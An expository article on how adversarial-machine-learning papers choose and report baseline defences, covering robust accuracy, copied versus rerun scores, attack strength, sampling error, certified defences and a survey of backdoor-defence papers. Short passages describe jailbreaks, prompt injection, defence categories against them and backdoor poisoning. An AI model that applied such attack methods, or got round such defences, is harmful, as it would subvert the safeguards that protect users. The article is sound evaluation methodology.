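# Choosing baseline defences for comparison in adversarial machine learning

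## What a baseline defence is and where its numbers come from

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A paper that proposes a new defence has to show that the defence improves on what already exists, so it includes a table comparing the new defence's scores with those of selected existing defences. These existing defences are called baseline defences.

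Authors choose which defences go in such a table and whether to copy each score from an earlier paper or measure it again. Either choice can make the new defence look better or worse than it is, and the authors usually hope for a particular result.

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Attackers usually target them with adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as inputs designed to force a machine learning system into an error. Typically the attacker changes the pixels of an ordinary photograph too slightly for a person to notice.

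### One comparison table

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, proposed a purification defence, meaning one that cleans an image before the classifier receives it. ADBM modifies an earlier defence called DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then runs a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. The hope is that the attacker's change goes out with the noise. Li and colleagues compared the two with ten other entries on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Four of the twelve rows, in per cent of test images classified correctly, are these:

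| Defence | Family | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | Average of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wang and colleagues' 2023 model | Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 | 36.06 |
| DiffPure | Purification | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 | 49.1 |
| ADBM | Purification | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 53.5 |

The "clean" column gives accuracy on unaltered images. Defences usually reduce this accuracy, and readers need to know by how much.

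The next three columns give robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Each column has its own perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change an image. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. A pixel stores each of its three colours as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of their squares, so under either one the attacker can make a few large changes.

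The budget is part of a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, which is the assumption used in this table. They also insist that a threat model is part of the defence, because without one no experiment could count against the claim that the defence works.

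The table supports more than one ranking. Li and colleagues point to the last column, where ADBM beats DiffPure by 4.4 points and the adversarially trained model by 17. On the ℓ∞ column alone, the adversarially trained model beats ADBM by 23 points. Its developers trained it only on ℓ∞ attacks, and it does badly on ℓ1 and ℓ2. Li and colleagues trained ADBM on ℓ∞ attacks too, so they present the ℓ1 and ℓ2 columns as a test against unfamiliar threats. That is a reasonable test, but a reader who cares about the standard ℓ∞ setting would rank the adversarially trained model above ADBM.

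The column headings also leave out the attack. Suppose an attack A turns an image x into an altered image A(x) within the budget. Measured robust accuracy, R(A), is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. True robust accuracy is the smallest R(A) over every attack that the threat model allows. Nobody can run them all, so the measured figure is in effect an upper limit on the true one, and the difference between them is the overestimate. When Li and colleagues tried four published attacks on DiffPure at 8/255, its measured robust accuracy ranged from 81.40 down to 51.13 per cent, and a stronger attack of their own lowered it to about 46 per cent.

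A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of that defence. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, on the adversarially trained models. On the purification defences they used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, which repeatedly makes small changes to the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. They adapted PGD to the defences' randomness by averaging 20 random runs at each of 200 steps. The rows of one table therefore come from different attacks. This is probably right, although it looks unfair, because the aim is to give each defence the strongest attack available.

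The alternative can reverse a result. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.83 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its purification defence and 63.35 per cent for adversarial training, both under AutoAttack. It also reports 62.13 per cent for the same defence, with the same type of classifier, under the averaged PGD attack. The definition of robust accuracy requires using the lower figure, which turns the purification defence's lead of 12 points into a deficit of one. The purification defence in *NADD* (2026) likewise trails adversarial training under PGD and leads it under AutoAttack.

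Some papers instead report attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) defines the attacker's payoff as one minus robust accuracy, which would put the ℓ∞ success rate against ADBM at 52.3 per cent. Other authors count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives roughly 48 per cent for the same experiment.

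### The families of defence

A defence family is a group of defences that work by the same basic mechanism. For image classifiers there are four main ones.

In adversarial training, developers generate attacked images during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The protection is in the model's weights, so running the model takes no extra computation. However, training takes much more computation, and the protection may not carry over to other kinds of change, as the 8.48 in the table shows.

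Purification cleans each input before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. This suits a developer who lacks the resources to retrain a large model. The cleaning slows down every prediction. If it involves randomness, it also makes the defence hard to attack properly, so its robustness is hard to measure.

Detection adds a separate check meant to recognise and reject attacked inputs. Calculating robust accuracy then requires a rule for counting rejections, including rejections of harmless images. Without that rule, a detector's robust accuracy can't be fairly compared with a purifier's.

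Certified defences come with a proof that no change to the input within a given budget can alter the prediction. In randomised smoothing, the best-known method, the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and the most common label becomes the prediction. The margin of that vote determines how large a change is provably unable to alter the prediction. The guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented, but Fenaux and colleagues say such defences are often impractical because of the computation they require.

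The types of defence overlap. ADBM is a purifier trained on attacked images. The purifier in *FlowPure* (2025) learns a direct path from attacked images to clean ones and can also serve as a detector.

Language models face different attacks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something that its developer intended to prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn it away from what the user asked for. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sorted twelve defences against the two into four groups:

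- Prompting defences change the text around the request. One of them, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model keeps to it.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks, much as adversarial training does for images.
- Filtering defences use a separate model to screen what goes into the main model or what comes out.
- Secret-based checks rely on a value that the attacker does not know. A developer can, for instance, ask the model to repeat a hidden code word after reading a document, and treat the document as hostile if the model fails to.

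The last group is hard to reconcile with the rule that the attacker knows everything. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues allow a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

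Two more threats have their own defences, and therefore their own baselines. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data, and later sets off with a chosen trigger. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

### Reported, rerun and retrained numbers

Researchers can get a baseline's score in three ways. They can copy it from the paper that proposed the baseline, which gives a reported result. They can test the original authors' released model or code again, which gives a rerun result. Or they can train the baseline again under their own settings, which gives a retrained result.

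Copying a baseline's scores from an earlier paper takes almost no work, and the researchers who proposed the defence presumably tuned it well. But the two papers may have tested different things, and scores can be miscopied. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) took their scores for ADBM, DiffPure and one other purifier from Li and colleagues' table, so even the scores for ADBM's rivals were second-hand. They marked the scores as copied, but gave ADBM's ℓ1 score as 53.5, which is Li and colleagues' average over the three norms. The ℓ1 score in the original table is 49.6. The error overstates the baseline's robustness but doesn't change the ranking.

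Another error understates a baseline. Several purification rows in Dou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table match Li and colleagues' figures to the last digit, which suggests they were copied. The row labelled with a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues contains Li and colleagues' numbers for a different method, a 2022 variant of DiffPure. It lists an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 22.07 per cent, but Li and colleagues measured 43.75 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' method. The new defence scores 62.13 per cent, so it would have beaten the correct figure too, but a later paper that copies from this table will report the baseline at about half its measured robust accuracy.

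Rerunning the defences lets researchers test them all under an attack they choose, but the first drawback is computing time. The averaged PGD attack needs 200 × 20 = 4,000 gradient calculations per image, each through the whole cleaning process. For the 512 test images on which Li and colleagues evaluated DiffPure, that comes to about two million calculations per run, and they ran the attack three times. Computing time also determines which baselines are included. Li and colleagues left out one rival, a classifier made from a diffusion model, because it takes thousands of times as long as DiffPure to classify an image.

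The second difficulty is getting the code to work. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 defence papers with public code but could not get most of the implementations running after a few hours of manual effort, largely because of outdated libraries and missing documentation.

Rerunning a baseline still leaves open which settings to use. DiffPure originally took 100 denoising steps. Li and colleagues gave ADBM five steps, with a faster sampling method, and applied the same settings to DiffPure for fairness. With these settings, DiffPure scores 42.2 per cent under the ℓ∞ attack, 5.5 points behind ADBM. They had also measured DiffPure in its original configuration under the same attack, and it scored 45.83 per cent. That narrows the gap to about two points, with an uncertainty of about two points on ADBM's own score. The original configuration is far slower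 and lowers clean accuracy by two points, so either choice is defensible. But a table entry for DiffPure reflects its settings as well as the method, and here the settings account for more than half of ADBM's ℓ∞ gain.

Retraining takes the most compute. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues could use a diffusion model that others had released. They had to train their own for their other datasets, and they report that a full training run takes about ten times the 30,000 steps they used to fine-tune ADBM. Retraining is sometimes unavoidable. *NAPPure* (2025) deals with alterations such as blurring and warping, on traffic signs as well as CIFAR-10, and the older purifiers' papers offer few results to copy for that setting. It trained the same diffusion architecture on each dataset for all the purification methods, replacing DiffPure's original one "for both improved performance and fair comparison".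 This removes one difference between the methods, but it also makes the baseline partly the work of the researchers running the comparison, so its score depends on how much care they took with it.

### What the comparison is meant to show

The right baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is progress over the best existing method, the table needs the strongest known defence for the same threat model, from any family. A purification paper that lists only purifiers can show at most that its purifier is the best. Li and colleagues included four adversarially trained models, so readers can see that ADBM is well behind in the ℓ∞ column.

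To show that a complicated defence is worth its added complexity, a paper should compare it with a simple one. *BiRQA* (2026) does this for models that judge image quality instead of classifying images. Under AutoAttack, the undefended model has an accuracy of 0.376. Flipping the input image at random raises that to 0.422, and DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, raises it to 0.452. The flip takes almost no computation but achieves about 60 per cent of DiffPure's gain. If the table had included only the undefended model and DiffPure, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from diffusion. When a defence modifies an older one, the unmodified version serves a similar purpose, as DiffPure does in the ADBM table.

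Beating an undefended model is the weakest claim a defence can make. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the undefended model scores zero, so almost any defence beats it. The undefended row is still useful as a test of the attack. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists an undefended classifier under several attacks. Within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0.00 per cent, but the paper's PGD attack leaves it at 55.86 per cent. This may be because ten steps at the paper's default size of 0.007 would move the image by at most 0.07, about a seventh of the budget. An attack that fails on more than half the images when nothing is defending them is a poor test of the defences in the same column, so DiffPure's 85.74 per cent there should carry little weight.

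## Why numbers from two papers may not be comparable

A weak attack inflates the scores of the defences it tests, usually by different amounts, so the errors don't cancel out when a reader subtracts one score from another. The mismatch can be largest when the scores come from two papers whose authors each chose their own attack.

### Splitting a gain into two parts

Let R* be a defence's true robust accuracy and o(A) the overestimate under attack A. By definition,

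R(A) = R* + o(A), with o(A) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that the authors of a new defence test it with attack A and copy the score of an old defence that other researchers tested with attack B. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

R_new(A) − R_old(B) = (R*_new − R*_old) + (o_new(A) − o_old(B)).

The left side is the gain that readers see in the table. It equals the true gain plus the difference between the two overestimates.

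Suppose a new defence scores 60 per cent but has a true robust accuracy of 45 per cent, while an old one scores 50 per cent and has a true robust accuracy of 49 per cent. The new defence appears 10 points better but is 4 points worse, because its score is 15 points too high and the old one's is only 1 point too high. Anyone who switched to it would be less well protected, even though both scores accurately record an experiment.

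Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the same split for loss instead of accuracy. They call the overestimate the model's "obscurity" to the attack, which is high when the attack fails to find many of the model's adversarial examples. They also point out that accuracy on a random sample of unaltered images is right on average, whereas accuracy under attack is biased upward, and testing more images does not correct this. In their experiments the bias reversed a ranking. PixelDefend, an early purification defence, scored 75 per cent on CIFAR-10 against 47 for adversarial training, but a stronger attack cut PixelDefend's score to about 10 per cent and left adversarial training's roughly unchanged.

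Unequal overestimates can also make a new defence look worse than it is. Suppose researchers attack their new defence hard and measure 50% robust accuracy when the true value is 48%, then copy a score of 60% for a baseline whose true robust accuracy is 40%. The new defence appears to be 10 points worse than the baseline when it is 8 points better. The researchers may never publish it, so errors of this kind are harder to find in the literature than inflated gains.

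Comparing numbers from two papers can overstate or understate a new defence's gain over a baseline, and we can't tell by reasoning alone which is more common. Authors want their defence to win, and no outsider has attacked it yet, which suggests that gains are inflated. But outsiders haven't attacked most of the baselines either. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

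Testing both defences with the same attack helps, but the attack can still overestimate the robustness of one more than the other. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with defences that add dummy classes, which are extra outputs for the attack to aim at. A standard attack such as AutoAttack tries to make any wrong class score higher than the right one, and the dummy class is the easiest to raise. The attack then counts as a success, but the altered image does the defender no harm. AutoAttack therefore severely overestimates the robustness of a dummy-class defence, while an ordinary classifier in the same table has no dummy class to inflate its result.

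Comparing numbers from two papers also assumes that both tested the defence in the same form. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail, credited with making a language model refuse harmful requests, that has an internal slot for text. With the same attack, prompts and judge, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled the slot. A stronger attack would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the text available to the defence during the test.

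### Choosing baselines by their reported scores

Authors usually want to compare against the strongest defences available, and the obvious way to find them is to look for the highest published scores. Here are three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Reported robust accuracy | True robust accuracy | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Q | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| S | 50 | 46 | 4 |

An author with room for one baseline picks Q because it has the highest reported score, even though it is the weakest of the three defences. A high score can come from a good defence or a poor test, so choosing the highest score favours poorly tested defences as well as good ones.

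The result of the comparison then depends on where the baseline's number comes from. Suppose the new defence has a true robust accuracy of 40, and its authors test it well and measure 41. If they copy Q's published score of 65, their defence loses by 24 points. If they rerun Q under the same strong attack and get 31, their defence wins by 10, and they can claim to have beaten the defence with the best published score. Yet P and S are both better than the new defence. Rerunning Q corrects its score but not the decision to use it as the baseline, so the authors would need to rerun all three candidates before choosing.

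The effect doesn't depend on figures as extreme as Q's. Suppose that true accuracies and overestimates vary independently across published defences, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_o, and that both follow normal distributions. Then for every point by which a defence's reported score exceeds the average, the expected overestimate rises by

σ_o² / (σ_R² + σ_o²)

points. If the two standard deviations are equal, half of a defence's reported lead over the average is overestimate. Real overestimates are never negative and probably aren't normal, so this is only a rough guide. It does suggest that choosing by reported score works well in a field where everyone tests carefully and badly in one where the quality of testing varies a lot.

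*Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) tested gradient inhibition and defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another. Distillation shrinks the gradients that attacks follow. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both defences scored higher than state-of-the-art adversarial training under PGD and under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. By the paper's own measure of robustness, both added very little, so an author who chose baselines by their PGD scores would have picked two weak defences over adversarial training.

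### Sampling error

Even with a perfect attack, the scores would contain some noise because authors test on a limited number of images. If a defence classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50 per cent accuracy, this is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 percentage points for the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images.

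The difference between two papers' results includes sampling error from both. If each paper used its own sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a reported gain of 3 points is weak evidence of a real improvement.

Choosing the defence with the highest published score as the baseline also makes the comparison less reliable. Suppose ten defences each have a true robust accuracy of 50 per cent, and each has a score from 1,000 images. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best-looking defence appears about 2.4 points better than it is. An author who copies its score compares the new defence with an inflated baseline. An author who tries ten equally good versions of a new defence on the test images and reports the best one inflates the new defence's score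 in the same way.

The figure of 2.4 points applies if the ten errors are independent, which is roughly true when ten papers each sampled their own images. If they all used the same images, the errors are correlated, because an image that is hard for one defence tends to be hard for the others. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure drops to about 1.7 points.

Two papers may test the same defence on different images. When Uesato and colleagues tested a randomised defence, they picked 1,000 images at random, whereas the original evaluation had used only images that every member of a fixed group of models classified correctly. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, used a random subset of 512 images because attacking DiffPure is so slow. It also tested older defences on the subset as a check. One adversarially trained model scored 31.06 per cent on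 the subset and 29.22 per cent on the full test set, a difference about as large as chance would produce with 512 images. The older defences kept the same ranking, so comparisons within the paper are fairly safe. But comparing DiffPure's score on the subset with another defence's score on the full test set adds sampling noise.

Testing two defences on the same images also lets researchers compare them image by image. If the defences have similar accuracy and disagree on 100 of 1,000 images, this comparison reduces the standard error of the difference from about 2.2 points to about 1. Researchers cannot do this if they copy only the overall accuracy from an earlier paper.

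Accuracy measured on few images has a wide confidence interval. *StyleAT* (2026) proposes a defence for face recognition and reports 95 per cent intervals from a bootstrap, which recalculates accuracy on 10,000 random resamples of the test pairs. On one dataset of 156 pairs, the new defence scored consistently higher than its rivals, but its intervals always overlapped with theirs. This is unsurprising, because the standard error for 156 pairs is 4 points at 50 per cent accuracy. The overlap doesn't show that the defences are equally good, since checking for overlap is a strict test for a difference when methods are tested on the same pairs. *StyleAT* rightly acknowledges that its advantage falls short of full statistical separation.

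### Static and adaptive scores side by side

Papers differ most in how much they overestimate robustness when one tests its defence only against static attacks and the other uses an adaptive attack. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) gave the example of a defence A that is 90 per cent effective against a fixed set of attacks and a defence B that is 10 per cent effective against adaptive attacks. He argued that calling A 80 points better is no fairer than comparing one network's accuracy on MNIST with another's on CIFAR-10. B's true robust accuracy is at most 10 per cent, but A's could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent.

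Carlini called this "the most common comparison made in the literature". He gave no count, so this is his impression of the field. But he was an experienced attacker, and had just helped to show that over half the defence papers accepted at a major 2018 conference claimed too much.

Carlini used a simple cipher to explain why static scores are so uninformative. The cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and the known attack shifts every letter back by 13. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack completely, but the cipher is no more secure, since the attacker only has to shift back by 14. He estimated that well over half of the 200 or more defence papers then available already stopped existing attacks, so a new defence that does the same has not improved on them.

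Carlini's page now directs readers to a 2019 guide he co-wrote, which says how to copy numbers from earlier papers. If a defence was first reported at 99 per cent accuracy and later work reduced that to 80, a new paper should list 80. "The original result is wrong," Carlini and colleagues write. Even the 80 is only an upper limit, and *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its own measurements as upper limits.

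*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, applies the rule by listing each defence's AutoAttack score beside its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score anyone has obtained. For the top three defences in an early version, the two figures differ by at most 0.06 points, so either gives nearly the same baseline.

Listing the baseline at its lower score, as the rule requires, makes the new defence look stronger by comparison. If the new defence scores 85, it trails a baseline at 99 but beats the same baseline at 80. Using 80 is still right, but the 5-point lead is meaningful only if the authors attacked their own defence as hard as others had attacked the baseline. The guide does tell authors to design adaptive attacks against their own defence and to try as hard as they can to break it.

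The strongest attack can also vary from image to image. Suppose attack X fools a classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and attack Y fools it on images 41 to 80. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60 per cent. An attacker who uses whichever works on each image leaves only 20. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging. In symbols, authors should report

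mean over x of min over a of f(a(x)),

where f(a(x)) is 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly under attack a and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging first and then taking the lowest average gives the 60. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) calls the per-image method attack bundling and warns that a table of many separate attacks, without the combined result, can make a defence look stronger than it is. In practice, according to Carlini and colleagues, the worst single attack often comes very close to the combined figure.

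The method also gives each defence a single score. If defence A does better against attack X and defence B does better against attack Y, the comparison does not depend on which attack a reader prefers.

Language model defences have the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that attacks rarely succeed against the best defences on static tests, but that adaptive attacks on those defences succeed up to 50 per cent of the time. The static tests covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which took far more resources to run, covered 40 drawn from a group described as vulnerable. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases, and with 40 cases the standard error near 50 per cent is about 8 percentage points.

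An attack described as adaptive can be weaker than a static one. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically generates prompt injections aimed at a given defence. Against weak defences, these subtle injections sometimes succeeded a few percentage points less often than a blunt static command. A real attacker could try both, so the paper concludes that the attacker's true success rate against each target is at least the higher of the two results.

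### A table of copied results

*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) collects results for many defences from the original papers. Four rows of its MNIST table show how little those numbers have in common. The last two columns give attack success rates in per cent, and the budgets are ℓ∞ limits for pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

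| Defence | Attack | Budget | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | FGSM | 0.010 | 8.90 | 0 |
| Defensive distillation | JSMA | Not given | 95.89 | 0.45 |
| Certified training | PGD | 0.1 | 81.68 | 4.11 |
| Adversarial training | PGD | 0.3 | 74 | 10.70 |

MagNet combines a detector with a purifier, and JSMA is an attack that changes a few pixels instead of all of them slightly.

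The last column is not evidence that adversarial training is a worse defence than MagNet, although MagNet ranks first of the four there and adversarial training last. The attack on adversarial training took 40 steps and had 30 times the budget of the one-step attack on MagNet. With no defence, the attack used on MagNet fooled the classifier on only 8.9 per cent of images, so no defence could have lowered its success rate by more than 8.9 percentage points. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of the attack it faced by more than 63 points. This doesn't prove that adversarial training is the better defence, because the two were tested against different attacks.

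In their discussion, Bhambri and colleagues name MagNet and another detector, feature squeezing, as the only defences that reduce attack success to zero. Their table gives the attack and settings for each row, so a careful reader can see that the test conditions differ. The table also includes a MagNet row for a much stronger attack, which succeeded every time without the defence and 0.2 per cent of the time with it. But an author who reads only the discussion, or sorts the rows by the last column, would favour defences that their developers had tested weakly.

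Authors who have to copy numbers can at least describe the differences. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) compares its models with results from the literature. It warns in its notes that the copied results may come from different architectures and from PGD with other numbers of steps and restarts, and that one earlier paper used a budget of 7.65/255 instead of 8/255. It leaves another paper's results out of the main table because the budgets did not match. Readers can't correct for these differences, but they know not to put much weight on a small gain.

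### Certified numbers

Certified defences avoid the overestimate. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, defines certified accuracy as the number of test samples verified to be robust divided by the number of all samples. Because the proofs cover every allowed change, no stronger attack can reduce the figure. If C is the certified accuracy, then

C ≤ R* ≤ R(A).

A model's true robust accuracy lies between the minimum researchers can prove and the accuracy they measure under attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) narrowed this range from both ends for classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by finding successful attacks on some images and proving robustness for others. For one CIFAR-10 model trained to be provably robust, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) improved PGD until the measured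 accuracy was within 0.46 points of the proven minimum.

A defence's true accuracy under the threat model is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under any allowed attack. So if a new defence's certified accuracy is higher than an old defence's accuracy under any one allowed attack, the new defence has higher true accuracy, apart from sampling error and provided the threat model is the same. If the certified accuracy is lower, the comparison is inconclusive. For example, a defence with 40% certified accuracy may still be better than one with 50% measured accuracy under attack, because the first defence's true accuracy may be above 50% and the second's may be below 40%.

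Two certified numbers may not be comparable either. Many proof methods fail to certify some safe images, which leaves C below R*. A higher certified score can therefore come from a better proof method rather than a more robust model.

Researchers can use an exact verification method to check the ranking that an attack produces, because it computes robust accuracy rather than a bound on it. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) did this for networks with heavily simplified weights. Some of the networks trained against larger changes had higher verified accuracy but lower accuracy under PGD, so the PGD ranking was wrong even though every network was tested with the same attack.

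A certificate also applies only to one trained model and the inputs tested. In randomised smoothing, the size of the guarantee depends on how well the base model, the classifier to which smoothing is applied, labels noisy images. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) shows that a baseline's score can shift for reasons unrelated to attacks. The researchers first got lower results for the standard smoothing method than its inventors had published. They traced the difference to their test set of 200 images, on which accuracy was about 2 points lower than on 500 images or on all 10,000. Their own training settings then raised the baseline by about 3 points.

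Random variation in training can matter much more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. All ten reached about 99.4 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. With a budget of 0.007, their certified accuracy on the same 100 images averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. In a second experiment, on photographs of frost on Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao also examined 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals.

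This doesn't show that the 11 gains are luck. Le and Cao trained their networks without trying to make them robust, and the budget of 0.007 is less than a tenth of the 0.1 in the certified training row above. They also chose budgets at which certified accuracy was falling from high to low, where differences between networks are easiest to see. Networks trained for certification may vary much less. Still, a reported certified score describes one trained model, and a researcher who correctly retrains the baseline may get a different number.

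Carlini and colleagues note that the guarantee also depends on the proof being correct. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can make a proof wrong. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose these errors, in which 3 per cent of the verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

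## Surveys of the defences that papers compare against

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) records which baselines appear in the comparison tables of a large number of papers on backdoor defences. SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in security research. The 2020 survey of certified defences with the same label is a different work.

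For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the attacker's trigger that cause the hidden behaviour. A good defence brings this rate close to zero while keeping accuracy on clean inputs high.

### What 183 papers compared against

Abad and colleagues surveyed 181 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five on AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They added two papers from elsewhere because other authors often use their defences as baselines. For each paper, they recorded the baselines, attacks, datasets, model types and metrics, whether the code was public, what the defender needed to know or have, and whether the authors considered an adaptive attacker.

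Papers typically compare a new defence with five or six others. If each of the 183 papers compared its defence with six of the others, the comparisons would cover at most 1,098 of the 16,653 possible pairs, or 7 per cent. So for most pairs, neither paper tests its defence against the other's, and a reader who wants to know which is better may have to combine numbers from different papers.

Abad and colleagues cite four of the papers that have no baseline defence. One appeared in 2020, when the nine conferences had published only four earlier backdoor defences, so it had few to compare against. Another proposes a theoretical framework and does not test it against any specific backdoor attack.

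The five most used baselines all date from 2021 or earlier, although 159 of the 181 conference papers appeared in 2022 or later. STRIP (2019), the second most used, checks inputs for triggers while the model is running. Fine-Pruning (2018), the third, removes neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate and then retrains the model briefly. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL, 2021), the newest of the five, tries to train a clean model on poisoned data.

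This is weaker evidence of outdated comparisons than it seems, because a total over the whole period favours old defences. A defence from 2021 could be a baseline in all 159 of those later papers, but one from 2023 could be a baseline in only the 84 papers from 2024 and 2025. If authors were equally likely to pick either one, the older defence would appear in almost twice as many comparisons. Comparisons with recent defences are also split among more candidates, since the nine conferences published 51 defences in 2023 alone. The age of the newest baseline in each paper would be a fairer measure. Abad and colleagues recorded the information needed to calculate it, but they don't report it.

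The totals also don't show why authors chose these defences. An author might include Fine-Pruning because reviewers expect it, the code is easy to run, earlier papers have numbers to copy, or it is easy to beat. The comparison table would list it in every case. Abad and colleagues suggest that a lack of clear guidelines often leads researchers to choose simple or easily implemented baselines. This is plausible, but they inferred it from reading papers and running code, without asking the authors.

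Another gap matters for anyone deciding whether to copy a baseline's score. The list of things that Abad and colleagues recorded doesn't include whether a paper's baseline numbers were reported, rerun or retrained results. Two of their other counts do bear on the question:

- About 80 per cent of the papers release code. For the remaining fifth, an author who wants to measure the defence again has to write it from the description or ask for the code.
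- About 58 per cent consider an adaptive attacker (roughly 67 per cent at the security conferences and 55 per cent at the AI conferences). Any score copied from the other 42 per cent is therefore a static one, and may be far too high.

The review's introduction claims that authors "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 58 per cent. The count is the better guide, although it includes any paper that considered an adaptive attacker, however weak the attack.

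The figures for datasets are similarly inconsistent. According to the introduction, 73 per cent of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to the conclusion, 73 per cent were tested only on those two. Most papers use three datasets, so the introduction is probably right. Only about 20 per cent of papers use ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so an author who wants to compare defences at that scale has few published scores to use.

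All these figures describe backdoor defences, mostly for images. They may not hold for defences of language models, or for defences against adversarial examples, where RobustBench's public ranking makes strong recent baselines easier to find.

### The rule for choosing defences to test

Abad and colleagues also ran defences themselves, so they had to choose which ones to include, just like the researchers whose work they were reviewing. The abstract says there are 16 defences, but the list of contributions says 15. Sixteen is correct. The table of selected defences lists 16, and the results cover 13 that clean data or repair or filter a model, plus three that detect whether a model has a backdoor. Two defences share a row in the table, which may explain the 15.

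They chose defences by four criteria. Each defence needed public code that ran. The set had to include at least one defence from each major combination of categories, such as the stage at which a defence acts and whether it inspects inputs, internal features or model weights. Within a category, they preferred work from 2022 to 2024 unless an older defence took a fundamentally different approach. They also favoured defences with standard interfaces and few software dependencies.

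The code requirement saves the testers from reimplementing a defence badly, but it excludes at least a fifth of the literature, along with every defence whose code no longer runs. Nobody knows whether the excluded defences are better or worse on average, so the winner among the 16 is only the best of those that are easy to obtain.

Choosing defences from each category keeps the largest category from dominating the set. Nearly 60 per cent of the reviewed defences act on a model after training, a third act during training, and fewer than 5 per cent only clean the data beforehand. The 16 chosen defences include two of that last kind, MetaSift and a clustering method. That is a larger share than in the review, and MetaSift proved very important. However, one or two examples can't represent a category with dozens of members. If the chosen post-training defences do badly, a better one may exist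 among those left out.

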